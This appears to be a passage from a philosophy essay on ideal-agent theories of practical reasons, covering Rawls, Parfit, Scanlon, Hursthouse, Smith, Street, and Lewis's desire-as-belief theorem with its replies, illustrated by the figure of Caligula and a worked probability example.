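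Whether this is a fault depends on what the theory is for. Many people already want fair institutions but disagree about which ones are fair. Rawls can help them turn a vague commitment to fairness into definite principles. Assuming the commitment doesn't make those principles trivial, since Harsanyi started from a similar idea of impartiality and arrived at average utility instead. Firth and Adam Smith can defend themselves in the same way if their aim is to explain what moral judgement is. But the assumption is a serious fault in a theory meant to derive ethics from rationality alone, because impartiality between people is a large part of what such a theory has to establish.

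Behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, Caligula doesn't know that he enjoys other people's suffering, so he would choose laws against torture to protect himself. Once he knows who he is, he can admit that he would have chosen them and ask why that should matter to him. Ronald Dworkin pointed out that a hypothetical agreement doesn't bind someone as an actual one does. Rawls's answer is that the veil represents conditions of fairness that we accept or could be persuaded to accept. Caligula may not accept them, and Rawls didn't claim that he must be irrational if he doesn't. Rawls wrote of people who would gain nothing, by their own standards, from being just that "their nature is their misfortune".

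## Ideal agents who respond to reasons that do not depend on desire

Rawls was prepared to say that people like Caligula are unlucky in their natures without saying that they have made a mistake. Objectivists think that Caligula has made one. His victims' pain counts against hurting them, and this gives him a reason to stop even if stopping would serve nothing he wants. On this view, an ideal agent notices such reasons and responds to them. If $R$ is the set of things the agent has reason to want for their own sake, then the ideal counterpart's final desires are simply

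$$D^* = R$$

The actual agent's desires, $D$, don't appear on the right-hand side, so the theory satisfies independence. $R$ can vary a little between people. If one man enjoys chess and another enjoys gardening, each has reason to want what he enjoys, because enjoyment is worth having. But an objectivist can deny that enjoying cruelty is worth anything. Caligula would then have no reason to torture people, whereas Smith's theory and Schroeder's both seem to give him some reason to do it.

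### Parfit's and Scanlon's accounts

Parfit argues for reasons that do not depend on desire by starting with reasons to do something as a means to an end. Suppose a man has a reason to catch a train because it will take him to a hospital, and a reason to go to the hospital because the treatment will end his pain. Each reason gets its force from the next. Parfit thinks every such chain must rest on a fact that gives someone a reason to want something for its own sake, such as what the pain is like.

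A Humean can reject the first step of Parfit's argument, that the man has a *reason* to catch the train. As Smith points out, we can criticise someone for not wanting the means to his ends without supposing that there are reasons for any desire. His only fault may be incoherence. So Parfit's argument will persuade only people who already accept that step, though most people do.

Parfit also explains goodness in terms of reasons. In the sense he cares about, something is good, roughly, if facts about its nature would give people strong reasons to want, choose or preserve it. Thomas Scanlon holds a similar view, which philosophers call the buck-passing account because it passes the role of providing reasons from goodness to other facts. If a town is quiet and sunny, those facts are reasons to go there, and the town's being good is not a further reason.

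In *Three Kinds of Moral Rationalism*, Smith describes Scanlon's view as the claim that "is a reason for" names a relation between four things: a consideration, an attitude, a person and that person's circumstances. For example, the ice on a bridge is a reason for a driver crossing it at night to fear a skid. Only attitudes that Scanlon calls judgement-sensitive can stand in this relation. An ideally rational person would acquire such an attitude on judging that there was sufficient reason for it, and lose it on judging that there wasn't. Belief, intention, desire, fear and admiration are judgement-sensitive, but a headache isn't. Reasons for action are reasons for the intentions that produce the actions.

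An objectivist needs more from an ideal agent than Scanlon's definition of an ideally rational person requires. Suppose Caligula judges that other people's suffering is worth wanting for its own sake, and therefore wants it. His desires match his judgements perfectly, so by Scanlon's definition he may be ideally rational. To exclude him, we must also require that an ideal agent's judgements about reasons be *correct*. This requirement isn't formal, since we can't tell whether someone meets it without knowing what there is reason to want.

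### The virtuous agent

Virtue ethics contains a similar ideal. In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), Rosalind Hursthouse holds that an action is right if and only if a virtuous person, acting in character, would do it in the circumstances. A virtuous person is honest, just and kind, and a kind person wants to relieve people's pain for their sake. These concerns come from the description of the virtues and don't depend on what the person being judged is like, so Caligula's cruelty doesn't change the standard we judge him by.

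Robert Johnson objected in 2003 that a habitual liar who is trying to reform may need to keep a record of his lies, while a virtuous person has no lies to record. This is the same difficulty as the one about the lost walker and the map, and we can solve it in the same way, by asking what a virtuous person would advise the liar to do.

The charge of circularity is harder to answer. If kindness is caring about other people as much as one should, the virtuous person is just someone who has the right concerns. Hursthouse tries to avoid this by defining a virtue as a trait that human beings need in order to flourish, but this definition has a similar problem. Some cruel people seem to flourish if that means being healthy, long-lived and satisfied. We could say that a cruel life never counts as flourishing, but then we have already decided that cruelty is bad. Hursthouse can say that virtue, like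 giving up smoking, gives most people the best chance of flourishing, but a tyrant like Caligula, if his power were secure, could reply that he is an exception.

### Whether the ideal agent does any work

Some critics object that an ideal agent of this kind doesn't explain anything. A perfectly accurate thermometer would read 30 degrees on a 30-degree day, but the reading wouldn't make the day hot, and nobody could build such a thermometer just from the instruction that it should always be right. Similarly, if torture is wrong because of what it does to the victim, saying that an ideal agent wouldn't want to torture anyone adds nothing.

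This is a serious defect only in theories meant to explain reasons in terms of what an ideal agent would want, such as Smith's 1994 theory and the full-information theories. Parfit and Scanlon deliberately explain the ideal agent in terms of reasons instead.

Objectivists can also explain why idealisation is worthwhile. Enoch's objection about the watch doesn't apply to them, because they hold that there are independent facts for corrected desires to track. Information, imagination and calm are valuable because they usually make people better at recognising reasons, and an objectivist can stop correcting desires when doing so no longer helps people recognise them.

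Circularity also needn't make objectivism empty. "An ideal agent wants what there is reason to want" is almost uninformative, but an objectivist can add that everyone has reason to want less pain, no matter whose it is, or that knowledge is worth having even when it makes people unhappy. These claims are definite enough to dispute, and together they would describe the ideal agent in detail. But the objectivist can't offer that description to Caligula as independent evidence for the claims.

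### Whether the notion of a reason can be basic

For Scanlon, if someone asks how a consideration counts in favour of an attitude, we can only answer that it does so by providing a reason. Smith replies that we can often say more. Suppose a friend tells me I should believe that the Earth is flat, and I ask why. She might say that she will pay me a million dollars if I believe it, or that the horizon looks flat. If I then ask how these considerations count in favour of the belief, she can say that the money makes the belief desirable to have, and that the horizon's appearance supports its truth because things are generally the way they look. Only the horizon's appearance is the kind of reason to which beliefs are by nature sensitive.

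Desires can't be true, so we need a different account of reasons for them. Smith takes one from Thomson, who argues that each of these attitudes has a condition under which it is correct. A belief is correct if it is true, fear is correct if its object is dangerous, and a final desire is correct if its object is desirable for its own sake. A reason for an attitude is then whatever supports the claim that its condition is met. If Thomson is right, the buck-passing account goes in a circle:

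- Something is desirable if there are reasons to desire it.
- A reason to desire something is a consideration that supports the claim that it is desirable.

Smith concludes that we must explain desirability without using the notion of a reason.

An objectivist can answer that every explanation relies on some notion it doesn't explain. Mathematicians, for example, explain a great deal in terms of sets without defining set membership. Smith's account of reasons for desire also relies on the notion of desirability, and if we can't explain that, he has only replaced one basic notion with another. G. E. Moore took the objectivist's position in 1903, treating goodness as a simple property that nobody could define.

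Smith thinks that if desirability is a basic property, as Moore holds, it is unclear why it should be correct to desire the things that have it. We can explain why it is correct to have true beliefs, because beliefs combine with desires to guide action and do this reliably only if they are true. Smith offers the missing explanation for desires by explaining desirability in terms of what ideal agents want.

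He also recalls an older objection in his 2024 article. Two situations that are alike in every natural respect must be equally desirable. If desirability were a further, non-natural property, it would be hard to see why it could never vary while the natural properties stayed the same. An objectivist could reply that the badness of agony is simply a necessary truth, but this adds another unexplained claim to the theory.

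These are real problems, and Parfit and Scanlon probably have to accept them, but the alternatives have problems too. Smith's own explanation depends on a derivation with several doubtful steps, and the full-information theories explain reasons but allow Caligula to have the wrong ones. It seems reasonable to accept a notion as basic if every attempt to explain it excludes reasons that we are more certain of than the explanation.

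### How anyone could know about such reasons

Objectivists usually rely on reflective equilibrium. Scanlon adds that each subject has its own standards of proof. We can show by mathematical methods that there is a prime number between 20 and 25 without also finding the number in space. Scanlon thinks that, similarly, if we reach a conclusion about reasons by reasoning well about them, nothing outside that subject can overturn it.

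Scanlon's argument protects ethics only from challenges that come from outside it. Smith's two philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, both reason about reasons in the approved way and still reach opposite conclusions. An objectivist can follow McGrath and say that one of them may be right even if he could never convince the other. But a community of Caligulas might start from the judgement that suffering is worth wanting and reason just as carefully from there. They could use Scanlon's argument to dismiss our objections as coming from outside their subject. The objectivist would insist that they started in the wrong place, but he needs to explain why we were luckier.

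In a 2006 article on Darwin and realism about value, Street argued that it would be a remarkable coincidence if natural selection had given us true beliefs about reasons that had no influence on it. People who thought they had reason to care for their children left more descendants, and would have done so whether or not there was any such reason. One reply is that evolution gave us a general ability to reason, which has also led people to mathematical discoveries that were no use to their ancestors. That may be right, but philosophers agree far less about what is worth wanting than mathematicians do about proofs.

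### How reasons could move people

Suppose that an objectivist persuades Caligula that his victims' pain is a reason for him to stop. This belief might not make him want to stop. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu holds that reasoning can change a desire only if a desire is already among its premises. On this view, Caligula would need some prior desire, such as a desire to do what he has reason to do.

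Scanlon defines an ideally rational person, whose desires follow his judgements, while Sinhababu describes how human beings work, so their views conflict less directly than they might seem to. If Sinhababu is right, Caligula's new belief may leave him unmoved. He would then be irrational by Scanlon's standard, but the reason would still exist. However, Williams argued that a reason must be something a person could act on after deliberating correctly, and an objectivist who accepts this needs to show how the belief could lead to the desire.

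Lewis (1999), in *Desire as belief*, first published in 1988, discusses a case in which a belief about the good seems to overcome an agent's desires. A philosophy department must choose between Neiss, an affable old friend, and Meane, who is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You want Neiss as a colleague, but you reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that appointing him would be good. Lewis answers that your vote also comes from a desire, the desire to appoint the best candidate. He calls this desire cold and your desire for Neiss warm, since you look forward to Neiss's company.

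An opponent could accept this and say that the cold desire comes from the belief. Perhaps an ideal agent wants each thing exactly as much as he believes it to be good. If so, we could specify all his desires just by giving him the right beliefs about value.

### Lewis's theorem

Lewis argued that no rational agent could be like this. Let $P(A)$ be the probability an agent gives to some proposition $A$, and $V(A)$ the strength of her desire that $A$ be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let $A^\circ$ be the proposition that it would be good if $A$ were true. The desire-as-belief thesis is that for every $A$,

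$$V(A) = P(A^\circ)$$

Lewis also assumed Invariance, which means that learning that $A$ is true doesn't change how desirable she finds it. He gave a short proof in 1996, in *Desire as belief II*:

1. By the thesis, her desire for $A$ is now $P(A^\circ)$.
2. If she learns $A$, the thesis still applies, so her desire for $A$ becomes $P(A^\circ \mid A)$, the probability that $A$ is good given that it is true.
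3. By Invariance, her desire for $A$ hasn't changed.
4. So $P(A^\circ \mid A) = P(A^\circ)$. Whether $A$ is true must tell her nothing about whether it is good.

This independence has to hold whatever else she learns, and it doesn't. Suppose $A$ is the proposition that the town council has closed the high street to cars. She thinks it is as likely as not that the council has closed it, and as likely as not that closing it would be good. She also regards the two questions as unrelated, so she gives each combination a probability of $\tfrac14$:

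| | Closing it is good | Closing it is not good |
|---|---|---|
| The street is closed | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The street is open | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A reliable friend now tells her that at least one of the two propositions is true: the street is closed, or it would be good to close it. This rules out the bottom right-hand case. The other three remain equally likely, so each has a probability of $\tfrac13$. Closing the street is good in two of them, and therefore

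$$P(A^\circ) = \tfrac23$$

But if the street is closed, only the two cases in the top row remain, and closing it is good in one of them:

$$P(A^\circ \mid A) = \tfrac12$$

The thesis therefore implies that she should want the street closed to degree $\tfrac23$ now, and to degree $\tfrac12$ once she learns that it is closed. Invariance requires these to be equal. The drop makes sense, because while the street might be open, her friend's remark is evidence that closing it would be good. Once she knows that the street is closed, that alone explains why the remark was true, so the remark is no longer evidence that closing it would be good.

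Requiring only that desires be close or proportional to beliefs about goodness doesn't help. Hájek and Pettit (2004) note in *Desire Beyond Belief* that a desire can be much stronger or much weaker than the corresponding belief.

The theorem doesn't show that nothing is good or that there are no reasons, and Parfit's and Scanlon's claims about reasons don't depend on the thesis. The theorem is also a problem for a subjectivist who says that a rational person wants things to the degree that she believes they would satisfy her considered desires, because Lewis's proof works just as well if $A^\circ$ means that $A$ would satisfy those desires. Graham Oddie described the dilemma this creates for an ideal agent in 1994. Either her desires don't match her beliefs about value, or she fails to revise her beliefs in the standard rational way.

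### Replies to Lewis

Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek proved a stronger version of the theorem in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), but they also suggested ways to avoid it. One is to use causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would cause rather than by what it is evidence for. Another is to say that the theorem applies only to hyper-idealised agents. This second reply might satisfy someone interested in ordinary people, but it doesn't help a theory of ideal agents, because hyper-idealised agents are its subject.

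Many replies reject Invariance. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, argue that it contradicts the decision theory Lewis was using, Richard Jeffrey's. In Jeffrey's theory, $V(A)$ measures how welcome the news of $A$ would be, and news that is certain in advance has a value of zero. For any proposition $B$, this gives

$$V(B)P(B) + V(\text{not-}B)P(\text{not-}B) = 0$$

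Let $B$ be the proposition that you will survive an operation. If the probability of survival is 0.5, learning that you will survive might be worth 10 and learning that you will die $-10$. If the probability rises to 0.99 and the difference between these values stays at 20, the good news is worth only 0.2 and the bad news $-19.8$. You care just as much about living, but you already expected to live. So $V(B)$ depends on how likely $B$ is.

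One might object that goodness isn't like news, since a rescue is just as good when it is certain. Stefánsson and Bradley answer that the objective ranking of possible worlds can stay fixed while the zero point moves. This seems right, and it removes the main premise of Lewis's proof. Invariance still has defenders, though. Stefánsson notes in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability* that Jeffrey accepted it, or at least something that implies it.

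Even without Invariance, the simple thesis faces a counterexample. Suppose two friends, Ann and Bob, fall off a boat. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, and almost certain that it would be good to save both. But you want both saved about twice as much as you want Ann saved, and a probability close to 1 cannot be doubled. If you were 90 per cent sure that saving Ann would be good and 95 per cent sure that saving both would be good, then under the thesis, you could want both saved only about 5 per cent more. If six friends were in the water and you wanted all of them saved six times as much as any one, your confidence that saving a particular one would be good could be at most one in six.

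The thesis fails here because it treats goodness as all or nothing. In *Desire, belief and expectation* (1991), Broome proposed that a rational person wants things in proportion to their *expected* goodness:

$$V(A) = \sum_i i \times P(A \text{ is good to degree } i)$$

If you are certain that saving Ann is good to degree 1 and that saving Ann and a second person is good to degree 2, you want both people saved exactly twice as much as you want Ann saved. Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents should accept this claim. Stefánsson and Bradley show that it is consistent with decision theory, provided that the content of the propositions about value isn't fixed.

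In *Desire-as-belief revisited*, Bradley and List (2009) keep Invariance and restrict what an agent can learn. They describe a possible world by two components, its ordinary facts and its facts about value. If the agent's probabilities for the two components are independent and she learns only ordinary facts, the probabilities stay independent and the contradiction does not arise. In the high street example, the problem came from a remark that mixed ordinary facts with facts about value.

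But people often learn about value from facts. If the council usually makes sensible decisions, the news that it has closed the street is evidence that closing it was good. Bradley and List accept that such correlations can exist, and think we should give up Invariance when they do, because learning that something is true can unsurprisingly change how good we think it is.

Hájek and Pettit exploit a different gap in the proof. Lewis assumed that "closing the street is good" expresses the same proposition throughout. If it means something like "I approve of closing the street", the proposition depends on the speaker's state of mind and may shift whenever her probabilities do. Lewis had foreseen this reply and thought it made victory too easy. This reading is certainly no use to an objectivist, because it would make "torture is good" true when said by Caligula, who approves of torture.

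Hájek and Pettit offer another version that an objectivist could accept. A doctor might choose the drug that promises the most benefit given her evidence. The right choice depends on what she believes, but what counts as a benefit does not depend on her. Her desire for each option can match her belief that it is right in this sense, even if goodness does not depend on her attitudes.

Perhaps the most useful reply for an objectivist is one that Lewis himself left standing. As Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, explains, Huw Price suggested that a rational agent's desire for $A$ should equal the probability that $A$ is good *given that $A$ is true*. In the example of the high street, this is $\tfrac12$ both before and after the friend's remark, and learning that the street is closed doesn't change it either. Lewis replied that Price's proposal amounted to another theory,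 which he called Desire by Necessity:

$$V(A) = P(G \mid A)$$

Here $G$ is the proposition that something objectively good happens, and it is the same for every rational agent. Lewis called this theory comparatively simple and unproblematic and didn't try to refute it. Campbell thinks Lewis's opponents can avoid committing themselves to such a strong view by letting the standard of goodness differ between agents. But an objectivist wants the standard to be the same for everyone, so the strong view suits him.

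An objectivist's ideal agent can therefore be perfectly coherent, with a single final desire for $G$ and beliefs that determine how much she wants everything else. But as with any consistent set of preferences, the reverse set is just as coherent. Someone who wanted $G$ *not* to happen could follow the rule

$$V(A) = P(\text{not-}G \mid A) = 1 - P(G \mid A)$$

Decision theory has no objection to him. The objectivist does, because he holds that what is good is worth wanting.
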